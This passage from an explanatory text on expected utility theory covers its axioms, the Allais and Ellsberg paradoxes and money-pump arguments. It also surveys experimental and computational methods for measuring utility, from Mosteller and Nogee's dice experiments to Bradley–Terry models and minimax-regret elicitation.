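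Exact indifference is hard to observe, so experimenters can test an equivalent condition that doesn't require it. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixtures of A and C must be better than B and others worse. *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* reports that monkeys' choices in such a test were consistent with continuity.

### Why only the zero and the unit are arbitrary

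Suppose that another function, *v*, also represents the customer's preferences by its expected value. Any outcome *x* is exactly as good as a *u*(*x*) chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, because that is how we defined *u*(*x*). The two must therefore have the same expected *v*:

*v*(*x*) = *u*(*x*) × *v*(best) + (1 − *u*(*x*)) × *v*(worst) = *v*(worst) + (*v*(best) − *v*(worst)) × *u*(*x*).

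So *v* is *u* multiplied by a positive constant, *v*(best) − *v*(worst), plus another constant, *v*(worst). If we give "lost" a utility of 50 and "on time" a utility of 150, "late" must have a utility of 50 + 100 × 0.7 = 120. Conversely, multiplying every utility by a positive constant and adding another constant changes every expected utility in the same way, so the order of the lotteries stays the same. The utility is therefore cardinal.

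### What the number does not mean

The theorem doesn't imply that the agent calculates anything. *Information Theory for Agents in Artificial Intelligence, Psychology, and Economics* notes that the economic reading of rationality doesn't require an account of the psychological processes behind a decision. Russell and Norvig's one-rule vacuum cleaner is an example of an agent that can be rational without calculating.

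R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa listed several misreadings of the theorem in their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957). One is to say that an agent prefers A to B because A has a higher utility, when A has the higher utility because the agent prefers it. Another is to choose the less risky of two lotteries with equal expected utility because the agent dislikes risk. This counts the agent's attitude to risk twice, since the utilities already reflect it. Luce and Raiffa also warned against comparing one person's utilities with another's.

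Differences in von Neumann–Morgenstern utility don't measure strength of feeling, though it is hard to avoid reading them that way. Suppose two customers both feel that a late delivery is exactly halfway between a lost one and an on-time one. Each is offered a choice between a delivery that is certain to be late and a gamble in which it is either on time or lost. The first customer doesn't mind gambling and is indifferent when the chance of on time is 0.5. The second dislikes gambling and is indifferent only when the chance is 0.7. If lost has utility 0 and on time has utility 1, late has utility 0.5 for the first customer and 0.7 for the second, even though they feel the same about all three outcomes.

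Ellsberg's 1954 article *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* distinguished the classic notion of utility from von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Moscati and Zappia (2024), in *Between Worlds*, credit Ellsberg with being the first to clarify the peculiar sense in which von Neumann and Morgenstern had used the term. In the same year, the statistician Leonard Savage cautioned against confusing their function with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations", as Quiggin (2002) recounts in *Expected utility*.

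We can still compare differences in utility if we read the comparison as a statement about lotteries. Bowling and colleagues show that A is better than B by the same amount as C is better than D exactly when a fair coin toss between A and D is as good as one between B and C. If the differences are unequal, the coin has to be weighted. For the cautious customer, the step from lost to late (0.7) is 7/3 times as large as the step from late to on time (0.3). Putting this ratio into their formula gives back the indifference we started with, between late for certain and a 0.7 chance of on time.

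### Getting probabilities and utilities together

So far the customer has known the probabilities. Usually nobody knows the exact chance that the canal path is flooded, and two customers may disagree about it. In an essay written in 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it, as Fishburn puts it in a review of such theories.

Ramsey's method starts with an event that the customer doesn't care about for its own sake, such as a coin toss. If the customer is indifferent between "on time if heads, lost if tails" and "lost if heads, on time if tails", the customer must consider heads and tails equally likely. The coin can then be used to measure utilities on a scale where lost is 0 and on time is 1. If a parcel that comes a day late is as good as a coin toss between on time and lost, its utility is 0.5. If a parcel that comes an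 hour late is as good as a coin toss between on time and a day late, its utility is 0.75. Further halving gives a finer scale.

We can then use the utilities to measure the customer's other beliefs. Suppose a parcel sent along the canal path arrives on time if the path is clear and is lost if the path is flooded. If the customer finds this option exactly as good as a parcel certain to arrive an hour late, the customer's probability that the path is clear is 0.75.

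Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences between acts, whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. An agent that would rather bet on a clear path than on a sunny afternoon, for the same prize, must think the clear path more likely. Savage's seven postulates ensure that these comparisons are consistent and fine enough to yield exact probabilities, and that lotteries built from those probabilities then yield utilities. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* describes the result as a unique probability measure and a utility function that is unique up to a linear transformation.

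The probabilities are unique only if each outcome is equally good in every state. Choices depend on the product of a state's probability and the utility of the outcome in that state. If we halve the probability of a flood and double all the utilities that apply during a flood, the products stay the same. We can rescale the other states in the same way so that the probabilities still add up to 1. A customer who minds a late parcel more on flooded days could therefore make the same choices as one who thinks floods are more likely. Savage's postulates require that preferences between outcomes don't depend on the state, but choices alone can't show that utilities are the same in every state.

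Savage's version of independence is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome in some state, changing that shared outcome must not change which act is better. Ellsberg tested the principle with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. In the first pair of bets, one pays $100 for red and the other $100 for black. In the second, one pays $100 for red or yellow and the other $100 for black or yellow. Many people prefer to bet on red in the first pair and on black or yellow in the second. The only change is that yellow pays $100 in both bets instead of nothing. No probabilities fit these choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse.

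Moscati and Zappia describe how Ellsberg presented the bets to leading decision theorists at seminars. Samuelson and Debreu obeyed the principle. Raiffa tended to violate it, but felt guilty and corrected his choices. Ellsberg reported that several others, including Savage, still violated it after reflection. This is a problem for Savage's defence of the postulates, which rested on the claim that a person who deliberates will accept them as sensible rules and want to follow them.

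### Money pumps

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a customer prefers a morning delivery to an afternoon one, an afternoon delivery to an evening one, and an evening delivery to a morning one. The customer has an evening slot. A trader offers to exchange it for an afternoon slot, then for a morning slot, then for an evening slot, charging a small fee each time. The customer prefers each new slot to the current one, so they accept every trade and end up with the original slot, having paid three fees.

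Poole and Mackworth's version needs only one strict preference in the cycle, because the customer "would just as soon" make the other two exchanges. An indifferent customer could also refuse those two, so the trader can pay the customer a cent for each and charge more than two cents for the exchange the customer strictly prefers, provided that the customer would pay that much.

Critics object that a customer who foresees the whole sequence would stop trading. Suppose any refusal ends the trading. The customer knows that taking the morning slot would lead to the last exchange and back to an evening slot. The customer prefers afternoon to evening, so they pay once for the afternoon slot and refuse the morning slot. The money pump fails even though the customer's preferences are still circular.

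In 2000 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz showed that foresight does not always protect the customer. Suppose the trader returns for three rounds whatever the customer does, and each time offers the slot that the customer prefers to the current one. The customer will accept in the last round. In the second round, refusing therefore leads to one more exchange and accepting leads to two. The customer prefers the result of two, so will accept in that round as well. In the first round, refusing leads to two exchanges and a morning slot, while accepting leads to three exchanges and an evening slot. The customer prefers evening to morning, so accepts all three offers and pays three fees to end up with the original slot.

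A customer could also avoid the money pump by deciding at the start to refuse every offer, or by dealing with someone else. The argument therefore shows that an agent with circular preferences can lose money if it decides each exchange on its merits. The conclusion that such preferences are irrational also requires the assumption that a rational agent shouldn't need such precautions against its own preferences.

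### Incomplete preferences

Poole and Mackworth defend completeness by arguing that an agent must act, and by acting it at least implicitly prefers one outcome to the other. But someone can pick an option without thinking it at least as good as the alternative. Suppose a delivery company can't decide whether it is worse to lose a parcel of family photographs or to deliver a wheelchair a week late. If the company were indifferent, a one-dollar refund to either customer would decide the question. If the refund makes no difference, the company has not ranked the two outcomes at all, even as equally bad. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as another pair that may be incomparable.

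In 1962 the game theorist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness. Under the remaining conditions, there is a function whose expected value is higher for A than for B whenever the agent strictly prefers A. But A may also have a higher expected value when the agent has no preference between the two, so we cannot tell from these values which pairs the agent can compare.

A set of utility functions can represent the preferences of an agent that doesn't rank every pair of options. The agent considers A at least as good as B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility. For example, suppose a delivery can be lost, late or on time. Two utility functions both assign 0 to lost and 1 to on time, but one assigns 0.6 to late and the other assigns 0.8. The agent can accept certain lateness or take a shortcut, which makes the delivery either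 on time or lost. If the chance of being on time is 0.9, both functions rate the shortcut above certain lateness, and if it is 0.5, both rate it below. At 0.7 the functions disagree, so the agent has no preference between the two options. Raising the chance to 0.72 doesn't change that, although the agent prefers a shortcut with a 0.72 chance to one with a 0.7 chance.

The agent still has to choose when the functions rank its options differently, and choosing carelessly can leave it worse off. For example, it might exchange the 0.72 shortcut for certain lateness and then exchange that for the 0.7 shortcut, which is worse than what it started with, even though it has no preference against either exchange. It can avoid this by remembering what it gave up and refusing any option that is worse than that by every function. An agent can therefore act on incomplete preferences, but its choices then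 depend on its past as well as its current options.

### Allais's choices

The French economist Maurice Allais presented the most famous objection to independence in 1953. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, give the original sums in francs. We can lay the lotteries out as 100 numbered tickets, as Savage did, with prizes in millions:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
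|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, winning 500 million a utility of 1 and winning 100 million a utility of *u*. Choosing A over B means that *u* > 0.1 + 0.89*u*, so *u* is greater than 10/11. Choosing D over C means that 0.1 > 0.11*u*, so *u* is less than 10/11. No utility function fits both choices. The table shows why the two choices together violate independence. On tickets 1 to 11, A has the same outcomes as C, and B has the same outcomes as D. On tickets 12 to 100, A has the same outcomes as B, and C has the same outcomes as D.

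Allais meant the example as an argument about what a rational person may choose. Someone might reasonably value the certainty of A, and no option in the second pair offers certainty. Savage also chose A and D at first, but after laying out the tickets he decided that D had been a mistake and switched to C.

Later researchers mostly used the Allais paradox to test how people actually choose. Blavatskyy and colleagues re-analysed 83 experiments with 9,152 observations and concluded that the paradox is fragile. It is more common when the prizes are large and imaginary and the middle prize is close to the highest, and less common when experimenters present the lotteries in stages. John Conlisk's 1989 experiments included both a basic and a three-step version. The pattern can reverse, as in experiments by Aurélien Baillon and co-authors (2016), where the risky option divided probability more evenly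 between the best and worst prizes.

*A simple test of expected utility theory using professional traders* (Haigh and List, 2005) compared students with traders from the Chicago Board of Trade. According to *Rethinking Economic Measurement Using Statistical Ensembles*, the first choice was between $7 for certain and a lottery with a 75% chance of $7, a 20% chance of $10 and a 5% chance of nothing. The second was between a 25% chance of $7 and a 20% chance of $10. The table compares these results with those of Conlisk, Baillon and a Japanese survey in *Genetic Factors of Individual Differences in Decision Making in Economic Behavior*.

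| Group | People | Consistent with expected utility | Allais pattern (A and D) | Reverse pattern (B and C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, basic version | 236 | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
| Conlisk, three-step version | 212 | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Haigh and List, students | 30 | 46.7% | 43.3% | 10.0% |
| Haigh and List, traders | 54 | 70.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Japanese survey | 1,199 | 44.4% | 49.5% | 6.2% |
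| Baillon, one version | 155 | 40.6% | 3.2% | 56.2% |

Careless choices would produce both kinds of violation, so the imbalance between them is more informative than their total. Among the students, 13 showed the Allais pattern and 3 the reverse. Among the traders, the numbers were 7 and 9, a difference that could easily be noise. Experience may have made the traders more consistent, but the groups are small, and people who are good at weighing risks may be more likely to become traders.

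People may violate monotonicity more often than independence. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) had each subject divide a budget 50 times between three assets, each of which paid out in one of three equally likely states. They measured inconsistency by how much of the budget a subject's choices wasted. With up to 5% waste allowed, 63.1% of subjects chose consistently with some utility function over portfolios. Only 28.0% also respected monotonicity, which a subject violates by, for example, buying more of an expensive asset than of a cheaper one that is equally likely to pay. Only 16.1% respected independence as well.

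For 85.1% of the subjects, the shortfall from ordering and monotonicity was larger than the extra shortfall from independence. Many alternatives to expected utility drop independence but keep the other conditions. They can account for the Allais choices, but by Dembo and colleagues' measure they leave most of the inconsistency unexplained. Dropping transitivity wouldn't help much either, because every subject with inconsistent choices had pairs of choices that contradicted each other, which theories that allow circular preferences can't explain.

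### How finely to describe an outcome

The Allais choices can be defended without giving up independence. *Counterfactual Desirability* discusses the common explanation that ending up with nothing is worse if one could have had a large sum for certain. "Nothing" in option B would then be a different outcome from "nothing" in option D. Suppose 100 million has a utility of 0.9 and "nothing, after turning down a certain fortune" has a utility of −0.2. Option B then has an expected utility of 0.1 + 0.89 × 0.9 − 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.899, just below A's 0.9. Option D has 0.1 and C has 0.099. Someone with these utilities therefore maximizes expected utility by choosing A and D.

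The philosopher John Broome pointed out in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that the same move can make any choices consistent. The customer with circular preferences could say that an evening delivery when morning was on offer is a different outcome from an evening delivery when afternoon was on offer. The preferences would no longer run in a circle, because no outcome would appear twice. If we may always split outcomes this way, transitivity and independence rule out no choices.

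Broome proposed distinguishing two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Regret at losing a guaranteed fortune may be such a difference, but the mere fact that another slot was on the list probably isn't. This gives the conditions some content again, but someone has to judge which differences are worth caring about, and consistency alone can't settle this. The theorems therefore depend on a judgement about what is good, which they were supposed to do without.

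Splitting outcomes also creates a technical problem, because constructing a utility function requires preferences between all lotteries over the outcomes. These include a lottery that gives "nothing, after turning down a certain fortune" to someone who was never offered a fortune. It is hard to say what such a lottery would be, let alone how good it is.

An engineer can avoid some of these difficulties by fixing the list of outcomes before observing any choices. If the list contains only "on time", "late" and "lost", a customer who accepts a shortcut on Monday and refuses an identical one on Tuesday has either been inconsistent or cares about something missing from the list. Adding the day of the week to the outcomes would make both choices consistent, but the engineer could test that explanation only by offering the same shortcut on another Monday and another Tuesday.

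## How is a person's utility function measured?

An experimenter measures a person's utilities by finding options the person is indifferent between and turning each indifference into an equation. Procedures differ in what the experimenter adjusts to reach indifference. All of them assume that the person chooses by expected utility, and most also assume that they take the stated probabilities at face value.

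| Procedure | What the person compares | What changes until they are indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability equivalent | A certain outcome, and a gamble between a better and a worse one | The probability |
| Certainty equivalent | A certain outcome, and a gamble between a better and a worse one | The certain outcome |
| Selling price | A gamble they own, and money | The price they name |
| Trade-off | Two gambles on the same event | One of the prizes |

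### Adjusting the odds or the money

The probability equivalent method, also known as the standard gamble, produced the utility of 0.7 for the cautious customer's late parcel. It suits outcomes that can't be adjusted, such as a particular illness, but the person must be able to distinguish a 0.70 chance from a 0.75 chance.

The certainty-equivalent method keeps the gamble fixed and varies the certain outcome until the person is indifferent between the two. Suppose someone is indifferent between $600 for certain and a gamble with a 0.4 chance of $500 and a 0.6 chance of $1,000. If we set u($500) = 0 and u($1,000) = 1, then u($600) = 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The gamble pays $800 on average, so this person would give up an average of $200 to avoid the risk. Coin-toss gambles can fill in the rest of the curve by repeatedly halving the utility intervals, as in Ramsey's method.

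The answers so far couldn't have counted against expected utility, because any amount between $500 and $1,000 would have given a utility value. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage explained in 1948 how further choices make the measurement testable. Moscati illustrates this in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* by supposing that the same person is also indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a gamble with a 0.2 chance of $10,000 and a 0.8 chance of $500. Then 1 = 0.2 × u($10,000) + 0.8 × 0, so u($10,000) = 5. A 0.12 chance of $10,000, otherwise $500, has an expected utility of 0.12 × 5 = 0.6, the same as $600 for certain. The person should therefore be indifferent between these two options, which they haven't yet been asked to compare. If they clearly prefer one, either they don't maximize expected utility or at least one of their answers was inaccurate.

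A simpler approach is to ask people to rate outcomes from 0 to 100. But even someone who always maximizes expected utility could give ratings that get only the order of the outcomes right, and averaging such ratings can lead to the wrong choice, as squaring the robot's utilities did.

### Asking for a selling price

Becker, Degroot and Marschak (1964), in *Measuring utility by a single‐response sequential method*, used a procedure that gets an indifference point from a single answer. Their subjects were two Yale students, who named the lowest prices at which they would sell wagers that paid between nothing and a dollar. Ordinarily, a seller has a reason to ask for more than their true minimum. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure removes that reason:

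1. The person owns a wager and states the lowest price they would accept for it.
2. The experimenter draws an offer at random, for example between 0 and 100 cents.
3. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the person sells the wager and receives the offer, not the stated price. Otherwise they keep the wager and play it.

The wager's owner can't gain by misstating what it is worth to them, and they may lose. Suppose it is worth 40 cents to them. If they say 50, the result changes only when the offer is between 40 and 50. With an offer of 45, for example, they keep a wager worth 40 cents to them when they could have had 45. If they say 30, the result changes only when the offer is between 30 and 40, and they might then sell the wager for 35 cents.

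A truthful selling price for a wager is its certainty equivalent. If u(0) = 0 and u($1) = 1, a price of 40 cents for a 0.5 chance of a dollar means that u(40¢) = 0.5. According to Moscati, the students' prices fitted expected utility better as they got used to the task.

Researchers often use a version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method for buyers. As *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) defines it, a buyer reports what a product is worth to them, and if the report is at least as high as a randomly drawn price, they get the product at that price. An honest report may still be inaccurate, because the buyer may prefer to guess rather than spend time finding out how useful the product is.

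The argument for honest bidding also depends on the sale taking place. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated texts written by AI models and then bid from a $15 allowance for premium access to their favourite model. The experimenters explained the procedure but did not carry out the sales, so participants lost nothing by bidding carelessly. The paper therefore treats the bids as hypothetical or only weakly incentivized.

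Real sales don't reliably reveal how much a person values an object either. *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* reports that the highest possible offer influenced the prices sellers stated. The range of offers should make no difference, since honesty is best for every possible offer. Perhaps some sellers took the highest possible offer as a hint about what the object was worth.

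The argument also has a theoretical gap, because it compares the wager with one offer at a time. This assumes that a seller's view of a 45-cent offer doesn't depend on which other offers were possible, but it might if the seller violates independence. *The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism is not necessarily incentive compatible* (Horowitz, 2006) extends the doubt to objects that, unlike wagers, involve no chance.

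### Measuring utility without known probabilities

The trade-off method works even if nobody knows the probabilities. In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, Wakker and Deneffe asked people to imagine that they had one of two diseases, without knowing which, and had to choose between two operations. The table shows how long they would live after each operation.

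| | If it is disease 1 | If it is disease 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Common operation | Somewhat more than 2 years | 6 years |
| New operation | 2 years | *Y* years |

Each person named the *Y* that made the operations equally good. The experimenters then replaced the 6 years with that person's answer and asked for a new *Y*, and repeated this twice more. The average answers of the 41 people in the final analysis were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years.

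To see what these answers mean, take someone who gave exactly the average ones. Let *q* be the probability that this person assigns to disease 2, and let *G* be how much better the common operation is than the new one if it is disease 1. The first two answers imply that

*q* × (u(11.3) − u(6)) = (1 − *q*) × *G*

*q* × (u(17.0) − u(11.3)) = (1 − *q*) × *G*.

The right-hand sides are equal, so u(11.3) − u(6) = u(17.0) − u(11.3), whatever *q* is. The five lifespans are therefore equally spaced in utility, and we can assign them 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The steps between them grow from 5.3 to 8.4 years, so an extra year adds less utility the longer the person already expects to live. However, the same people's certainty and probability equivalents implied different curves.

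The method requires *q* to be above zero and to stay the same across questions. Someone who treats a 25% chance as if it were 35% will still reveal the right utilities if they do so every time. But each question builds on the previous answer, so an early mistake distorts everything after it. The outcomes must also vary finely enough, and over a wide enough range, for an exact balance to exist. Wakker and Deneffe had to exclude four participants for whom no lifespan was long enough to balance the last question.

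### Poker dice at Harvard

In 1942 Friedman and the statistician Allen Wallis criticized an earlier experiment by the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone because its subject chose between imaginary goods. They thought a satisfactory experiment needed real choices with real consequences. Mosteller and Nogee met that standard in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951) by having ten Harvard students and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen gamble for small sums over about four months in 1949.

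Mosteller and Nogee gave each player a dollar at the start of a session. They showed the players a poker hand, such as 66431, and told them the odds of beating it with one roll of five dice. A player could refuse the bet, or accept it and either win a stated prize or lose 5 cents. The experimenters varied the prize rather than the odds because most people are more familiar with amounts of money than with probabilities.

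People rarely say they are indifferent, and the same player would sometimes accept a bet and sometimes refuse it, so Mosteller and Nogee defined indifference as accepting half the time. They set the utility of no change at 0 and of losing 5 cents at −1. If a player with a chance *p* of winning is indifferent, then *p* × u(prize) − (1 − *p*) = 0, so u(prize) = (1 − *p*)/*p*. If the player has a one-in-six chance of beating a hand, the prize that makes the player indifferent has a utility of (5/6)/(1/6) = 5. They used seven hands, with chances of winning from two in three to just under 1%, for which the prizes at indifference had utilities of 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 101.

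The method produced a curve for everyone except one student, whose choices were too erratic. The students tended to avoid risk, while the guardsmen tended to seek it. Mosteller and Nogee then used the curves to predict choices about more complicated bets, in which two hands were displayed and the prize depended on whether the player beat both or only the weaker one. They judged these predictions "not so good as might be hoped", though broadly in the right direction. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that utilities can be derived from bets than that those utilities apply to other bets.

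### Nonsense syllables at Stanford

In 1954, the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel set out to improve on Mosteller and Nogee's experiment. In *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (1955), they objected that its players had nearly always chosen between gambling and not gambling. If a player enjoys gambling for its own sake, that enjoyment distorts every utility. Davidson, Siegel and Suppes therefore mostly offered choices between two gambles, so that any enjoyment of gambling would be about the same for both.

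They also objected that Mosteller and Nogee assumed players believed the stated odds. Studies of betting had suggested that people treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. If the subjective probability and the utility are both unknown, an experimenter can't work out either from a single indifference.

The solution was to find an event that people considered exactly as likely to happen as not. Davidson and colleagues had dice made with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, because most people preferred to bet on one side of a coin. All 19 subjects were indifferent about which syllable to bet on, to within a cent.

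The probabilities cancel with this event, so if a gamble between *x* and *y* is as good as one between *v* and *w*, then u(*x*) + u(*y*) = u(*v*) + u(*w*). Davidson and colleagues assigned a utility of −1 to losing 4 cents and +1 to winning 6 cents. They then looked for four more amounts, *c*, *d*, *f* and *g*, one after another.

| Equally good options | Equation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| +6¢ or *c*; −4¢ for certain | 1 + u(*c*) = −1 − 1 | u(*c*) = −3 |
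| *d* or *c*; +6¢ or −4¢ | u(*d*) − 3 = 1 − 1 | u(*d*) = 3 |
| *d* or *f*; +6¢ or *c* | 3 + u(*f*) = 1 − 3 | u(*f*) = −5 |
| *g* or *f*; +6¢ or −4¢ | u(*g*) − 5 = 1 − 1 | u(*g*) = 5 |

These numbers imply indifferences that the experimenters did not use to calculate them. For example, a gamble between *g* and −4 cents should be as good as one between *d* and +6 cents, because 5 − 1 = 3 + 1. If a subject's choices failed such a check, Davidson and colleagues concluded that they had not measured that subject's utility on an interval scale. Mosteller and Nogee's design had no equally clear test.

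The subjects had answered an advertisement for work such as stapling at a dollar an hour, but instead gambled with two dollars of wages. Unlike the Harvard players, they almost always made the same choice when offered the same pair of gambles again. Changing a prize by one cent could switch their choice, so the experimenters knew each indifference point only to within a cent. These errors added up from one step to the next, so the experimenters drew an upper and a lower curve for each person. For one subject, *c* was a loss of between 10 and 11 cents and *g* a win of between 14 and 18 cents. If that person had valued every cent equally, *c* would have been a loss of 14 cents and *g* a win of 26.

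Fifteen of the 19 subjects passed the checks. Of the other four, two had not really wanted to gamble with their pay, and two were tense and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically. The experimenters had to adjust *c* for about a third of the subjects because the comparison that determined it included a sure loss, which could introduce the distortion they wanted to avoid.

The 1955 report lists eight people who were measured again, two of them twice, for a total of ten repeat sessions. Seven of the eight gave substantially consistent answers, and three reproduced their earlier answers exactly, days or weeks later. Moscati writes that the experimenters measured ten people again and that nine of the new curves were very similar to the old ones. "Nine of ten" is right if it counts sessions, because the one person whose answers were not consistent came back only once.

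Both experiments used small sums of money. The Stanford prizes ranged from a loss of 35 cents to a win of 50 cents, and the largest prize at Harvard was $5.07. Luce and Raiffa called the Stanford experiment "the most elegant in the area" but doubted that such measurements would apply outside the laboratory. Suppes agreed in 1961 that the studies were too fragile to support the large claims people made for utility theory, and he wanted utility measured in important decisions. He expected researchers in government and industry to do this soon, but according to Moscati, economists lost interest in the subject during the 1960s.

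### When the same person chooses differently

Mosteller and Nogee took their definition of indifference from Thurstone, who had asked people which of two lights was brighter and found that their answers varied from one trial to the next. In 1927 he turned that variation into a measurement. In a random utility model, option *i* has an average utility *uᵢ*, but each time the person considers it they experience *uᵢ* plus a random error, and they choose whichever option is higher at that moment. In the simplest version of Thurstone's model, the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing A over B is then

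P(A over B) = Φ((u_A − u_B) / (σ√2)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Equal utilities give a probability of 0.5, and a larger difference gives a probability closer to 1.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model in 1952 that is easier to calculate. Each option has a positive weight *w*, and

P(A over B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B)), where *u* = ln *w*.

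For example, suppose a customer chooses between delivery slots 60 times for each pair. The last column shows what the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model predicts.

| Pair | Actual choices | Predicted choices |
|---|---|---|
| Morning over afternoon | 39 of 60 | 36 |
| Afternoon over evening | 43 of 60 | 40 |
| Morning over evening | 42 of 60 | 45 |

The best-fitting weights are those that make the actual choices most probable. In this model, they make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Morning won 39 + 42 = 81 times, afternoon 21 + 43 = 64 and evening 18 + 17 = 35. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 reproduce these totals. With these weights, morning is predicted to beat afternoon in 3/5 of 60 choices and evening in 3/4 of 60, for a total of 36 + 45 = 81.

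The utilities are the logarithms of the weights: 1.10 for morning, 0.69 for afternoon and 0 for evening. Adding a constant to all three would not change the predicted choices, and the unit depends on how erratic the customer's choices are. Afternoon is 63% of the way from evening to morning. Fitting Thurstone's model by averaging the differences that each pair implies gives 64%. The choice of model makes little difference here because there are so few options and no extreme probabilities.

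In both models, if a person usually chooses A over B and B over C, they should choose A over C at least as often as they make either of those choices. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, call this strong stochastic transitivity. The customer's choices violate this by one choice, because morning beat evening 42 times and afternoon beat evening 43 times. A gap that small could easily be chance, but a large and repeated violation would mean that no set of utilities fits.

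Davidson and Marschak also point out where the method breaks down. Nearly everyone always chooses 6 cents over 5 cents, and $5,000 over nothing. If equal probabilities meant equal differences in utility, the extra cent would be worth as much as the $5,000. The models work only for options close enough that people sometimes choose either one. They also say nothing about risk, so a utility estimated from choices between delivery slots isn't automatically the right number to average over a lottery. (AI developers now use the Bradley-Terry formula to train reward models on people's choices between answers, and researchers have fitted Thurstone's model to language models' own choices.)

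### Choosing which questions to ask

The Stanford method needed outcomes that could change by a cent at a time. In *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model*, Davidson and Suppes (1956) wanted to measure the utility of things that don't come in such small steps, so they used long-playing records. Seven music students ranked six records and then chose between gambles, such as an even chance of Bach or Ives against an even chance of Weber or Beethoven. A random draw at the end of each session determined which of their choices counted, so the students could win the records.

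Each choice gives an inequality. If a student prefers the gamble between *x* and *y* to the one between *v* and *w*, then u(*x*) + u(*y*) ≥ u(*v*) + u(*w*). With six records, there are 35 choices that the ranking alone can't predict, and the resulting inequalities rarely all hold. Davidson and Suppes therefore allowed each inequality to fail by up to a fixed tolerance. They found the utilities that needed the smallest tolerance using linear programming, a method for finding the best solution to a set of linear inequalities.

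A large enough tolerance fits any set of answers, so testing the utilities required new choices. The utilities from the first two sessions gave clear predictions for 188 of the 385 choices in the last session, and 133 of those predictions (71%) were right. The rankings alone gave only 136 predictions, but these were almost as accurate, with 90 (66%) right.

Asking a person about every outcome soon becomes impossible. If five features describe a delivery and each has four possible levels, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 outcomes. But a program that has to recommend a route may need only rough estimates of a few of their utilities.

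Suppose an on-time parcel has a utility of 1 and a lost parcel has a utility of 0. The program has only bounds on the other utilities. A parcel that is an hour late has a utility *h* between 0.5 and 0.9, and a parcel that is a day late has a utility *d* between 0.1 and 0.5. On the canal path, the parcel arrives on time with probability 0.7 and is otherwise lost. On the main road, it arrives an hour late. On a third route, through a depot, it arrives on time with probability 0.5 and otherwise a day late.

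| Route | Expected utility | Possible range | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canal path | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Main road | *h* | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Depot | 0.5 + 0.5*d* | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.35 |

Regret here comes from not knowing the customer's utilities, rather than from not knowing whether the path is flooded. The canal path's regret is largest if *h* is 0.9, when the main road would have been better by 0.2. The main road's regret is largest if *h* and *d* are both 0.5, and the depot's if *h* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.1. The program recommends the canal path under the minimax regret rule, because its regret is at most 0.2 whatever the customer's utilities are.

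The computer scientist Craig Boutilier and co-authors used this rule to choose questions as well as recommendations, including in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation Using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (2006). One of their strategies is to ask about the outcomes that separate the recommended option from the rival that could beat it by the most. Here the rival is the main road, so the program asks about *h* by offering the customer a choice between a parcel that is certain to be an hour late and one that has a 0.7 chance of arriving on time and a 0.3 chance of being lost.

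If the customer prefers the gamble, *h* is at most 0.7, and the largest possible regret of the canal path falls to 0.05. If the customer prefers certain lateness, *h* is at least 0.7, and the program can recommend the main road with the same largest possible regret. If the program instead asked whether *d* is above 0.3, its best recommendation could still have a regret of 0.2 whatever the answer. The program can stop when the largest possible regret is too small to justify another question, even if it has not determined either utility exactly.

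In *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000), Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr describe a program that starts with a probability distribution over the utility functions a person might have. This distribution may be learned from similar people. The program then asks the person the question with the highest value of information, meaning the one expected to improve the decision most. It stops when the expected loss from its recommendation is below a set limit.

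In the delivery example, suppose that all possible values of *h* and *d* are equally likely. Before any questions, the best routes have an average utility of 0.7. After the question about *h*, the program takes the main road half the time, and its average utility in those cases is 0.8. Otherwise it takes the canal path, which averages 0.7. The overall average rises to 0.75, so the question is worth 0.05. The question about *d* is worth nothing, because even if *d* is above 0.3, the depot's average utility is only 0.7, the same as the canal path's.

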